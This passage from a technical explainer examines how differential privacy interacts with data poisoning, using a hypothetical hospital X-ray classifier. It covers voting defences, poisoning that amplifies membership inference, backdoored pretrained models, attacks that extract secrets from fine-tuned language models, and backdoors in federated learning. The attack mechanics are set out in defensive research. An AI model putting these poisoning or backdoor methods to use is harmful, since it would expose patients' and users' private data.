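Audits also catch software bugs. A bug that doubles the true $\varepsilon$ squares the factor in the group bound, and the classifier's accuracy would not reveal it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) compares four published DP-SGD methods with the guarantees they claim. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) re-examines the size of the remaining gap between provable and auditable privacy, which is still an open question.

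So the hospital may reasonably expect DP-SGD to resist more poisoning than the theorem guarantees. It can't quantify the extra resistance, because a future attack may be stronger than the ones it tested.

### Robust estimators and private ones

For statistical tasks simpler than training a network, such as estimating a population's mean from a sample, theorists have shown that differential privacy can yield robustness to poisoning and that robustness can yield privacy. An estimator is robust if its error stays below some $\alpha$ even after an attacker changes a fraction $\tau$ of the sample.

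If an attacker changes 500 of 50,000 tumour measurements, the median can move no further than the 49th or 51st percentile of the original data, whereas a single extreme entry can move the mean by any amount. But the exact median is not private, because it is taken directly from the measurement of the patient in the middle.

*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness alone does not guarantee privacy. Robustness guarantees assume that the clean data come from a well-behaved distribution, while differential privacy (DP) must hold for every possible dataset. DP also requires the result to be insensitive to ordinary records, and discarding outliers alone does not ensure this.

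Dwork and Lei proposed a way to bridge this gap in 2009 (described in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023). Their method starts with a proposed limit on how much a few records could change the estimate, tests privately whether the data meet it, and releases a noisy estimate only if they do. It works for many robust estimators, but its error is about $1/\varepsilon$ times the best possible.

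Asi and colleagues found a conversion that avoids this loss for low-dimensional problems. It gives each candidate answer $t$ a score, $\text{len}(D;t)$, which is the smallest number of records someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return $t$. It then draws an answer at random, with

$$\Pr[\text{answer}=t]\;\propto\; e^{-\varepsilon\,\text{len}(D;t)/2}.$$

Changing one patient's record changes every score by at most one, so each weight and the sum of the weights change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. Each probability is a weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which proves privacy for any estimator.

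The method's accuracy depends on the statistic's robustness. At $\varepsilon=1$, an answer that would become the median only if 20 records were changed is 1/22,000 as likely to be released as the true median. In a dataset of 50,000 patients, 20 changes barely move the median, so the likely answers are all close to it. With the mean, changing one record to an extreme value could produce any answer, so every wrong answer would have a score of one and the output would be close to random.

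The price in data depends on the number of quantities to estimate. In $d$ dimensions, there are exponentially more wrong answers, and the penalty has to outweigh them all. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the original estimator must tolerate

$$\frac{d\ln R+\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}$$

corrupted records, where $R$ is the size of the range of possible answers and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a single number with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $R=1{,}000$ and $\beta=1\%$, this is about 115 records. For a million parameters at $\varepsilon=1$, it is about 7 million, which is meaningless for a hospital with 50,000 images.

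The opposite conversion, from private to robust, follows directly from the group bound. If a private estimator has an unacceptable error 1% of the time on clean data, it has such an error at most 2.7% of the time after an attacker changes $1/\varepsilon$ records, so it is robust to that many changes. Combining the two directions, Asi and colleagues prove that when estimating a single number, the smallest achievable error under $\varepsilon$-DP equals, within a constant factor, the smallest achievable error when an attacker corrupts about $\ln(n)/\varepsilon$ of the $n$ records. In $d$ dimensions, the two errors may differ by a factor of about $d$.

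This robustness is modest because $1/\varepsilon$ records are usually a tiny fraction of the dataset. Georgiev and Hopkins showed in 2022 that a private estimator can withstand corruption of a constant fraction of the data if it almost never fails on clean data. When $\varepsilon=1$, the group bound allows 500 corrupted records to make failure $e^{500}$ times as likely, so the probability of failure on clean data must be well below $e^{-500}$. Some estimators provably meet this requirement, but no experiment could confirm that a neural network does.

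The conversion is also slow, because finding a score means searching through all the ways of altering the dataset. Asi and colleagues note that it preserves the robust estimator's accuracy but not its speed. In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) independently found essentially the same conversion and made it efficient in theory for some problems. If the robust estimator uses the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard search with a convex optimisation problem, the private version can often run in polynomial time.

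One of their results concerns the mean of a $d$-dimensional bell-shaped distribution with known spread. To estimate it within $\alpha$, their algorithm needs roughly

$$n\;\approx\;\frac{d}{\alpha^2}+\frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}+\frac{d\ln R}{\varepsilon}$$

records. With $d=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the first term, which applies even without privacy, is 10,000. The second is 1,000 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 10,000 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The same algorithm also tolerates a small fraction of corrupted records, which adds an error roughly proportional to that fraction. Privacy and poisoning robustness together therefore cost little more than privacy alone.

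Hopkins and colleagues say the equivalence holds for "nice enough" problems. Even for estimating a Gaussian mean, the general conversion requires more data than necessary when the goal is to limit the largest error in any coordinate. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the conversion from robust to private to design algorithms, and the reverse conversion to prove limits on what fast private algorithms can do.

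This theory fits deep networks badly. The theorems measure the distance between an estimate and a true value, but a network has no single true set of weights, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. X-rays also don't follow a known distribution, and no training method for large networks has the proven robustness that the conversion requires, so making the hospital's classifier robust would not provably make it private. The group bound still applies, because it covers any DP training procedure, so training the classifier with DP would give it a little provable robustness.

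### Training in parts and voting

The voting scheme described earlier trains each model on a separate part of the data, which provably limits the influence of each record, even when the models are deep networks. This limit helps against poisoning and is a good starting point for privacy.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies predictions against poisoning by training separate models on disjoint parts of the training set and taking a majority vote. On MNIST, this guaranteed the prediction for at least half of the test images even if an attacker inserted over 500 images into the training set. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn from small parts, the same guarantee held for up to nine inserted images.

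Besides separate parts, the certificate requires that adding a record not move other records between parts, or one poisoned image could change many models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the usual solution, which assigns each record to a part using a fixed function of that record's own content. Each model's training must also be deterministic, so that a model whose part is unchanged casts the same vote. As with the group bound, the certificate covers backdoors only if the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data; *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this assumption.

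Later designs strengthen the guarantees somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models in a controlled way, which makes some predictions harder to overturn. Further gains may be small. Under the lethal dose conjecture, a learner that needs $m$ clean records to be accurate can tolerate only about $n/m$ poisoned records in a dataset of $n$. If the hospital's classifier needs 1,000 images, the limit would be about 50 poisoned images out of 50,000, and a unanimous vote of 50 models tolerates 24. Voting would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as little data as any method can. The conjecture remains unproven in general.

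A certified vote isn't private, because at 25 votes to 24 one patient's X-ray could decide the answer, and each of the models may have memorised its own images. Private teacher ensembles, best known from the PATE method, deal with this by adding random noise to the vote counts. The hospital would keep the voting models, called teachers, to itself. It would use their noisy votes to label public X-rays, train a new "student" model on those labels, and release only the student.

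Changing one record can make one teacher switch its vote, which lowers one count by one and raises another by one. Adding Laplace noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each count therefore gives $\varepsilon$-DP for one answer, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the scale is 20. With 50 teachers split 38 to 12, this noise would reverse the result about 22% of the time. With 500 teachers split in the same proportion, it would do so less than once in 100,000 answers, but each teacher would have only 100 images to learn from.

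Every answer also uses some of the privacy budget. By simple addition, a thousand labels at $\varepsilon=0.1$ each give a total $\varepsilon$ of 100. Tighter accounting reduces this total considerably, especially when the teachers nearly all agree, but the hospital still can't ask for unlimited labels. It also needs public X-rays that resemble its own, and it must make sure nobody has tampered with them.

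The noisy vote keeps much of the plain vote's resistance to poisoning, but it makes an unchanged answer very likely rather than certain. If an attacker added 50 poisoned images and changed the votes of 50 of the 500 teachers, the lead would fall from 260 to 160, and the noise would still reverse the result in fewer than one in a thousand answers.

Both kinds of ensemble lose their guarantees if the models share anything learned from the whole dataset. If the hospital first trained a common feature extractor on all 50,000 images to make up for the small parts, one image could affect every vote. Levine and Feizi's second method shares the images across all the models and separates only the labels, so it certifies predictions against false labels but not against altered images like those with the technician's corner mark.

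## How poisoning and data filtering change what a model leaks

The poisoning attacks described so far aim to make a model give wrong answers. An attacker can also plant records in a training set to learn about other people's records in it. A hospital that can't keep poisoned images out of its data may therefore fail to protect its patients' privacy, even if its classifier finds tumours as well as before.

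### Making an ordinary record stand out

Suppose the insurer has the applicant's old X-ray, which shows a tumour, and bribes the technician at the partner clinic to help find out whether the hospital trained on it. They need to arrange the data so that the hospital's own copy, if there is one, changes the classifier's confidence about the X-ray as much as possible. Adding correctly labelled copies wouldn't help, because the classifier would then be confident whether or not the hospital already had the X-ray.

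*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this perfectly against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the majority label of, say, the five most similar training images. The attacker adds two copies of the X-ray labelled "tumour", two labelled "healthy", and a slightly altered copy labelled "healthy". If the original is in the training set, the five nearest images are the five exact copies, and "tumour" wins three to two. If it isn't, the altered copy is the fifth nearest, and "healthy" wins three to two. A single query is enough, as long as no other training image is closer to the X-ray than the altered copy.

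A similar attack works on neural networks, even though their predictions rarely depend on a single training record. The attacker adds a few copies of the target image, all given the same wrong label. A genuine record with the right label contradicts these copies, so it has a large error and strongly affects the weights. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, networks were at least 99.98% confident of the right answer whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies in the data, confidence never exceeded 2.4% in networks that had not trained on the genuine record, but reached 28.5% in those that had. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the network had trained on the record.

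The table shows how much poisoning improved the attacks. In the gender attack, the attacker knows every other attribute of a person in a census dataset, and a true positive is a woman correctly identified as a woman.

| What the attacker infers | Poisoned records | TPR at 0.1% FPR, before → after | FPR at 50% TPR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, CIFAR-10 | 8 per target | 7% → 59% | 24% → 0.05% |
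| Membership, CIFAR-100 | up to 16 per target | 22% → 69% | 2.5% → 0.025% |
| Membership of all other records, CIFAR-10 | half the training set | 9% → 16% | 24% → 3% |
| Gender, Adult census data | 16 per target | 1% → 30% | 39% → 1.2% |

If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the first row implies that poisoning raises the share of membership claims that are correct from about 41% to 86%. The gender result overstates the effect of poisoning, because the attack in the "after" figures also used shadow models and the earlier attack did not. Without poison, the earlier attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other attributes.

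Poisoning increases leakage most for the data that seemed safest. Among the 5% of CIFAR-10 images hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the TPR from 0.1% to 43%. Among the 5% easiest to identify, the TPR was already 73% and hardly changed. If a hospital tested its classifier on clean data and found that typical patients were safe, it would learn little about their risk under poisoning.

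Test accuracy would not reveal the attack either. Tramèr and colleagues targeted 250 images at once with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies, and test accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. An attacker targeting one patient would need only about eight mislabelled copies. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the copies, and a search for identical images with conflicting labels would probably find them. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) describes attacks that expose a whole class of records with little effect on accuracy, including versions in which the poisoned records have correct labels.

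### Secrets the attacker has never seen

In these membership attacks, the attacker already has the record or a similar one. Two papers from 2026 study attackers who try to recover text from language models without having seen it before.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) considers a company that tunes a model on questions and answers contributed by users. The attacker submits ordinary questions, along with example exchanges in which someone asks for a question on some topic and the reply is one of those questions. The tuned model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other users' questions. With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,040 genuine ones, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% for one model on mathematics data. The effect varied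 a lot, and for another model on the same data, 100 poisoned examples raised the share only from 2.3% to 2.8%.

The poisoned examples look like normal contributions, and filters mostly missed them. The best filter tested found 39% of the poison, and 63% of the examples it flagged were genuine. Most of the other filter settings found no poison.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on secrets with a known format, such as a nine-digit social security number. The attacker plants records that push the model away from other numbers in the same context, so it can fit the genuine record only by memorising it. In a small GPT-2 model, 100 poisoned records raised the probability of producing one person's number from 0.3% to 44%. Using 500 or more weakened the attack, so more poison does not always increase leakage.

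### What differential privacy still guarantees

The definition of DP covers every dataset, including a poisoned one. Let $D'$ contain the hospital's other images and all the poison, and let $D$ also contain the applicant's X-ray. These sets differ by one record, so the earlier limit on membership inference holds however many records the technician planted. Ignoring $\delta$, the TPR can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the FPR, so the 59% in the table is possible only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 590$, or about 6.4. The group-privacy bound on what poison can do to the classifier does weaken with every poisoned record, because it compares datasets with and without the poison.

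Poisoning can still increase the leakage up to that limit. A hospital that chose $\varepsilon=8$ because ordinary attacks on its classifier had failed would be relying on those attacks being weak, and poisoning makes them stronger.

Al Mamun and colleagues report that DP-SGD stopped their poisoned models from producing the secrets outright. They also claim that a second attack recovers secrets despite DP-SGD, by comparing the model's error on each candidate with its error on similar ones. DP limits this attack too. If a secret appears in one record and is equally likely to be any of $N$ values, the chance of guessing it from the model is at most

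$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{N}+\delta .$$

For a random nine-digit number at $\varepsilon=8$, the first term is about three in a million. A 50% chance would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 20, or about 6.2 if the attacker can narrow the candidates to 1,000. The second attack may therefore succeed when the guarantee is loose, the list of candidates is short or the secret is repeated across many records, but it can't defeat a small $\varepsilon$ that correctly covers the whole secret.

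Limiting each record's influence can help even without a DP guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues capped the error that any one training record could contribute. With a moderate cap, a single mislabelled copy still helped the attacker slightly, but further copies made the attack less successful at low false-positive rates than it was without poisoning. The ordinary membership attack worked almost as well as before, and the cap had no effect on the attacker who controlled half the data. A much stricter cap reduced the ordinary attack's success nearly to chance but lowered test accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still raise the attack's success up to threefold.

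### Learning about the whole dataset

Some secrets concern the dataset rather than any person in it. Suppose the technician wants to know how many of the hospital's images show a pacemaker, and plants $k$ such images labelled "tumour". Let $m$ be the number of genuine pacemaker images, a share $q$ of which show tumours. On a pacemaker image that gives the classifier no other clue, the best answer is the majority label, which is "tumour" when

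$$qm+k>(1-q)m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m<\frac{k}{1-2q}.$$

With $k=500$ and $q=5\%$, an answer of "tumour" suggests that the hospital has fewer than about 556 genuine pacemaker images.

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) presents an attack of this kind that needs only the model's predicted labels. In one test, a spam filter revealed what fraction of its training emails had a negative tone, although tone was not an input feature. *SNAP* (2022) does this with less poisoned data. On census data, its success rate was 34% higher than the earlier attack's, and it ran 56.5 times as fast.

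A 2021 survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*, warns that DP and cryptography may both fail to stop this leakage. DP hides whether one patient is in the data, but one patient barely changes the number of pacemakers. To hide a difference of 1,000 images with the group-privacy bound, the hospital would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 1/1,000. Keeping poisoned data out of the training set would stop the technician from making the classifier reveal more about the number of pacemakers, which is a protection DP does not provide here.

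### Pretrained models built to leak

Starting from a pretrained network reduces the drawbacks of both DP and voting schemes, but it also gives whoever made that network a way to attack. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with image-and-text models and language models so that they leaked far more about the private data someone later tuned them on, even though the attacker never had access to that data.

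The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how this works. For image-and-text models, the attacker raises the model's error on chosen records before releasing it. If the victim then trains on one of those records, the model's error on it drops sharply, while its error on the others stays high. For language models, the attacker instead makes the model memorise the chosen records. Later tuning makes it forget those missing from the victim's data, so its error on them rises again. Both versions also expose similar records that the attacker didn't choose. *PreCurious* (2024) finds that a manipulated language model can leak even when the victim tunes only a small part of it, an approach that otherwise seemed to protect privacy.

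Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a pretrained model's weights so that an attacker could reconstruct individual records from the fine-tuning data. They also found that tampered models allow attacks on DP training that come close to its theoretical limit, and concluded that loose guarantees are unsafe when the pretrained model is untrusted. A hospital could check every image from its partners and still be exposed through a pretrained model it downloaded.

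### The patients a filter exposes

If the hospital's filter removes the eight mislabelled copies of the applicant's X-ray, the classifier no longer learns the wrong label from them, and the genuine X-ray is no longer an exception. But a filter that discards the records with the largest errors could remove the genuine X-ray and keep the copies, because a classifier trained on the copies fits the genuine record poorly. This would hide the applicant's membership in the training data, but the classifier would still misclassify the tumour as healthy.

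Removing genuine outliers can also expose other people. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how easily LiRA could identify them, removed the top 5,000 and trained new networks on the rest. At an FPR of 0.01%, the attack had originally identified 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of those among the 45,000 remaining images. After the removal, it identified 0.6% of the members among those 45,000.

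At these rates, the attacker could identify about 750 people in a training set of 50,000 patients before filtering and 270 afterwards. This is an improvement overall, but only about 45 of the patients who stayed in the data would have been identifiable before, so filtering exposes about 225 remaining patients who were not identifiable earlier.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for why removing outliers exposes other records. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Adding 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled images did not reverse the effect, so spare capacity to memorise new records was not the cause either. Outliers seem to make similar records harder to detect. For one image, correct guesses about whether it was in the training data rose from 66% to 81% after they removed ten others.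 If a hospital has two X-rays of an odd tumour and discards the stranger one, the other becomes the only example of its kind.

The images were chosen by privacy risk, not with a poison filter, so a real filter could have a larger or smaller effect. The two methods would select some of the same images, though. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that records far from the centre of their class are especially exposed, and many poison filters are designed to detect those records.

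Deleting records at patients' request could have the same effect. An attacker could contribute records that hide a target and later ask the hospital to delete them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) raises this problem for European data-protection guidelines on testing whether a model is anonymous, because a model that passes may fail after retraining on slightly different data.

### Filters that leak and data that nobody may inspect

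A filter can also weaken a DP guarantee. Suppose the hospital removes outliers using an average over all its images and then trains with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=1$. One patient's X-ray could shift the average enough to change whether the filter removes ten others. The training sets with and without that patient would then differ by up to 11 records, and the patient's guarantee would weaken to $\varepsilon=11$.

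*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* avoids this by scoring each record using only the record itself and the current, privately trained model. If the hospital drops the 1,000 highest-scoring images, a new patient's image either stays in the data or is dropped in place of another image, which is then kept. Either way, the filtered datasets with and without the new patient differ by a single record, so filtering doesn't weaken the guarantee. In tests, the filter reliably removed planted outliers with a negligible loss of accuracy, and no other record became as exposed as the planted one had been under unfiltered DP-SGD. The filter could still discard rare but genuine cases, although the effect on minority groups was mild when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

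The results of data selection can leak information too. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) examines a setting where developers use private images only to choose similar public images, then train on the public ones alone. When 1,000 private CIFAR-10 images guided the choice, an attacker with the selection scores could identify 98.4% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Adding noise for a guarantee of $\varepsilon=10$ reduced this to 1.1%, about the same as guessing. A hospital could create a similar leak if it accepts contributed X-rays based on their similarity to its own patients' X-rays and tells contributors which ones it accepted.

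Someone has to see the X-rays to inspect them, and privacy rules or contracts may not allow a hospital to look at a partner's patient data. Two hospitals could instead train a classifier together using secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that hides each hospital's data from the other. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker controls half the training set, applies here. A dishonest hospital can follow the protocol, submit mislabelled images and learn more about the other's patients from the finished classifier. The honest hospital can't notice the mislabelling because the encryption that protects patients also hides the images. Running DP-SGD inside the joint computation would limit the leakage without anyone looking at the images, but with half the data mislabelled, the classifier could still be useless.

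## Federated learning, where hiding updates also hides poisoned ones

Two hospitals that train a classifier on encrypted data can't check each other's X-rays. Federated learning raises the same problem with many more participants, who keep their data and send only model updates to a server. Suppose the hospital trains its classifier together with 99 clinics. One training round works like this:

1. The server sends the current weights $w_t$ to $K$ participants chosen at random.
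2. Each of them trains the model on its own data for a short time.
3. Each sends back its update $u_i$, the difference between its new weights and $w_t$.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old weights:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}u_i .$$

The X-rays never leave the clinics, but an update can reveal a lot about them, and in some cases the server could reconstruct them. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In the usual design, each pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number for every weight, which one clinic adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clinics want to send 5, 7 and 9. If the secret numbers for the three pairs are 40, 13 and 22, the clinics might actually send 58, −11 and −26. Both sets of numbers add up to 21, but with large enough secret numbers, the server can't learn anything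 about a clinic's update from that clinic's message alone.

Most defences against poisoning need the individual updates. Suppose nine clinics send 0.1 for some weight and a malicious one sends 10. The average is 1.09, but the median is 0.1, so a server that uses the median ignores the attack. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that the total is 10.9, which it would also see if all ten clinics had sent 1.09.

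As a compromise, the clinics could use secure aggregation within small groups and let the server take the median of the group averages. One malicious clinic can spoil its whole group's average, so the median is safe only if fewer than half of the groups contain one. For 100 clinics, this gives the following limits.

| Clinics per group | Malicious clinics the median always tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hiding) | 49 |
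| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 100 (full secure aggregation) | 0 |

### Backdoors from a few participants

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one hidden update can plant a backdoor in the shared model. A malicious participant controls its own training and can send any update. In the model replacement attack, it trains a model with a backdoor and then enlarges its update so that the backdoor survives the averaging. This works best late in training, when the honest updates mostly cancel out.

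A single attacker in a single round raised the joint model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, without affecting its performance on the main task. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them reached 50% backdoor accuracy on average. Ordinary data poisoning needed far more participants for a similar effect, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many, 400 and 2.5% (about 2,000). On CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

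Many of these backdoors had naturally occurring triggers. One made the model classify green cars as birds. An attacker who plants such a backdoor never has to tamper with an input, whereas the technician in the hospital example has to get the corner mark onto later X-rays.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) describe these results inaccurately in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, a position paper they have since revised. They write that two phones among 20,000 achieved 94% success despite secure aggregation and differential privacy, but the original figures were eight participants among about 80,000 and 50% success. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against differential privacy, it remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced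 the model's accuracy.

Backdoors planted early in training faded quickly, but those planted after about 1,000 rounds tended to last. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic because it assumes a more powerful attacker. It also notes that when a lone attacker poisons gradually, the backdoor may disappear as other participants keep training. This is a fair objection to the single-round result. Still, an enlarged update is easiest to notice by its size, which secure aggregation hides.

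Giving up secure aggregation would not fully solve the poisoning problem. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum, a rule that adopts the submitted model with the closest neighbours, and found that it made the attack easier. Honest models varied so much that an attacker could get a backdoored model chosen by submitting several close to the current global model. Median aggregation blocks the enlarged update, but even without an attack it reduced word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%, because people write differently and the median discards much of what is particular to each person.

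### Which attacks noise stops

If the server can't inspect updates, participants could still limit their size and add noise. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compared two ways of doing this. With local DP, each participant trained with DP-SGD before sending an update. With central DP, a trusted server clipped the updates and added noise to the result. The $\varepsilon$ values for the two methods are not comparable, because in this paper local DP protects one record and central DP protects everything a participant contributes.

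The table shows results for 2,400 participants training a shared model to recognize handwritten characters. The server selected 24 of them in each round, always including one attacker.

| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Clipping updates at length 5 | about 90% | 37% |
| Clipping updates at length 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Clipping at 5 plus a little noise | about 90% | 16% |
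| Local DP, $\varepsilon=7.5$ | 82% | 47% |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon=3$ | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) | 10% |
| Central DP, $\varepsilon=8$ | 83% | 38% |
| Central DP, $\varepsilon=3$ | 78% | 6% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of DP stop backdoors better than clipping does, but this depends on the clipping length. The tighter clipping was about as effective as the strictest DP settings and barely reduced accuracy.

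Clipping barely improved privacy, however. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 with four participants, one participant tried to infer which examples were in the others' training data. Its guesses were right 75% of the time without a defence and 74% with clipping. Local DP at $\varepsilon=8.6$ reduced this to 55% and central DP at $\varepsilon=5.8$ to 52%, close to random guessing. Main-task accuracy fell from 82% to 68% with local DP and 69% with central DP.

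Neither kind of DP usefully stopped participants from inferring a property of someone else's whole dataset. With ten participants training on photographs of faces, central DP at $\varepsilon=8.1$ reduced the attack's score only from 87% to 85%. A stricter $\varepsilon$ of 4.7 left the model 57% accurate at its main task, telling men from women.

In the table's local DP results, the attacker added noise like everyone else. A real attacker has no reason to do so. When Naseri and colleagues let attackers skip the noise while everyone else added it, the backdoor worked better than with no DP.

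### How local noise magnifies false reports

Randomised response, the simplest form of local DP, shows why skipping the noise is so powerful. Suppose an app estimates what share of its users have had a tumour. Each user's phone stores the answer as a bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. It reports the true bit with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and flips it otherwise. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, reports are true only 52.5% of the time, so the server learns very little from any one report.

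Averaging these reports directly would give an answer close to one half whatever the true share was. To correct this, the server replaces each reported 1 with $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ and each reported 0 with $-1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ before averaging. The corrected average is right in expectation, but the distance between the two possible values is now

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

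Suppose 5% of the users are attackers whose true bit is 0 but who always report 1.

| ε | Value of a reported 1 | Value of a reported 0 | Distance | Shift in the estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.58 | −0.58 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | −9.5 | 20 | 0.53 |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attackers can make a rare condition appear to affect more than half of the users. If they lied about their bits but randomised them honestly, they would shift the estimate by only 0.05.

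More honest users don't reduce the attackers' effect on the estimate if the attackers' share stays the same. With a million users at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the random error in the estimate is about 0.01, but the 5% of users who are attackers still shift it by 0.53. Even 1,000 attackers, or 0.1% of the users, shift it by as much as the random error.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that no cleverer protocol avoids the problem, provided that it is non-interactive, meaning that the server doesn't adapt its questions to earlier answers. Because each message must be almost independent of the user's data, a large change in the data changes the messages only slightly. A server that can detect such slight changes will also react strongly to the slight changes an attacker makes. If an attacker controls $k$ of $n$ users, the worst-case error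 in estimating a share is at least of the order

$$\frac1\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac kn\right).$$

Attackers can do more damage when users have many possible answers. Suppose the server wants to know how often people use each word in a dictionary of $d$ words. Then $k$ attackers among $n$ users can distort the estimated frequencies by about $k\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$ in total, up to a logarithmic factor, so a fraction of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ of the users can make the result meaningless. With 10,000 words, that is roughly 1% of users at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.1% at $\varepsilon=0.1$. For averages of gradients, the fraction is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. Cheu and colleagues also found that protocols with the same accuracy for honest users can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation.

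### A limit on private and robust training

Federated learning takes many rounds, and each round depends on the earlier ones, so the theorem for non-interactive protocols doesn't cover it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove a limit that does. Their setting has the following quantities:

- $n$ participants, of whom up to $f$ are malicious. The server doesn't know which ones, and $f$ must be less than $n/2$.
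- $m$ records held by each participant.
- $d$ parameters to learn.
- $\varepsilon$, the DP guarantee for each honest participant's records, which covers everything that participant exchanges with the server.
- $G$, a limit on how different the honest participants are. The mean squared distance between their gradients and the average honest gradient is at most $G^2$.
- $\rho$, the expected loss of the final model on the honest participants' data, minus the lowest possible loss.

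Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, every algorithm has a worst-case error of at least

$$\rho\;\gtrsim\;\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nm^2}}_{\text{privacy}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}}_{\text{joint}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac fn\,G^2}_{\text{robustness}} .$$

The privacy term remains even if everyone is honest, and dropping the privacy requirement does not remove the robustness term. The joint term appears only when an algorithm has to provide both privacy and robustness.

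Allouah and colleagues prove the joint term using the fact that a robust algorithm must work for any group of $n-f$ participants, since any such group might be the honest one. They choose the other participants' data so that an accurate answer for every group also reveals the average of one participant's records, with an error of at most about $\frac{n-f}{f+1}\rho$. DP prevents anyone from learning that average with an error much below $1/(\varepsilon m)^2$, so $\rho$ can't be much smaller than $\frac{f+1}{n-f} \cdot \frac{1}{(\varepsilon m)^2}$.

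Whether the joint term matters depends on the system. The two invented cases below involve phones that help estimate ten averages and clinics that train a network with a million parameters.

| | 1,000 phones, 10 averages | 100 clinics, a million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious participants, $f$ | 100 | 10 |
| Records each, $m$ | 100 | 500 |
| $\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $G$ | 0.05 | 1 |
| Privacy term | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
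| Joint term | 0.001 | 0.0000016 |
| Robustness term | 0.00025 | 0.1 |

For the phones, the joint term is the largest. It is proportional to $\frac fn\cdot\frac1{\varepsilon^2}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. To bring it back to 0.001, the system could tolerate only 2.5% malicious phones instead of 10%. In general, where the joint term dominates, halving $\varepsilon$ at a fixed error cuts the tolerable malicious fraction to a quarter.

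For the clinics, the joint term is negligible. It exceeds the privacy term only when there are more malicious participants than parameters, and it exceeds the robustness term only when $1/(\varepsilon m)$ is greater than $G$. Allouah and colleagues' position paper presents the quadratic dependence on $\varepsilon$ without these conditions, so it sounds more general than it is.

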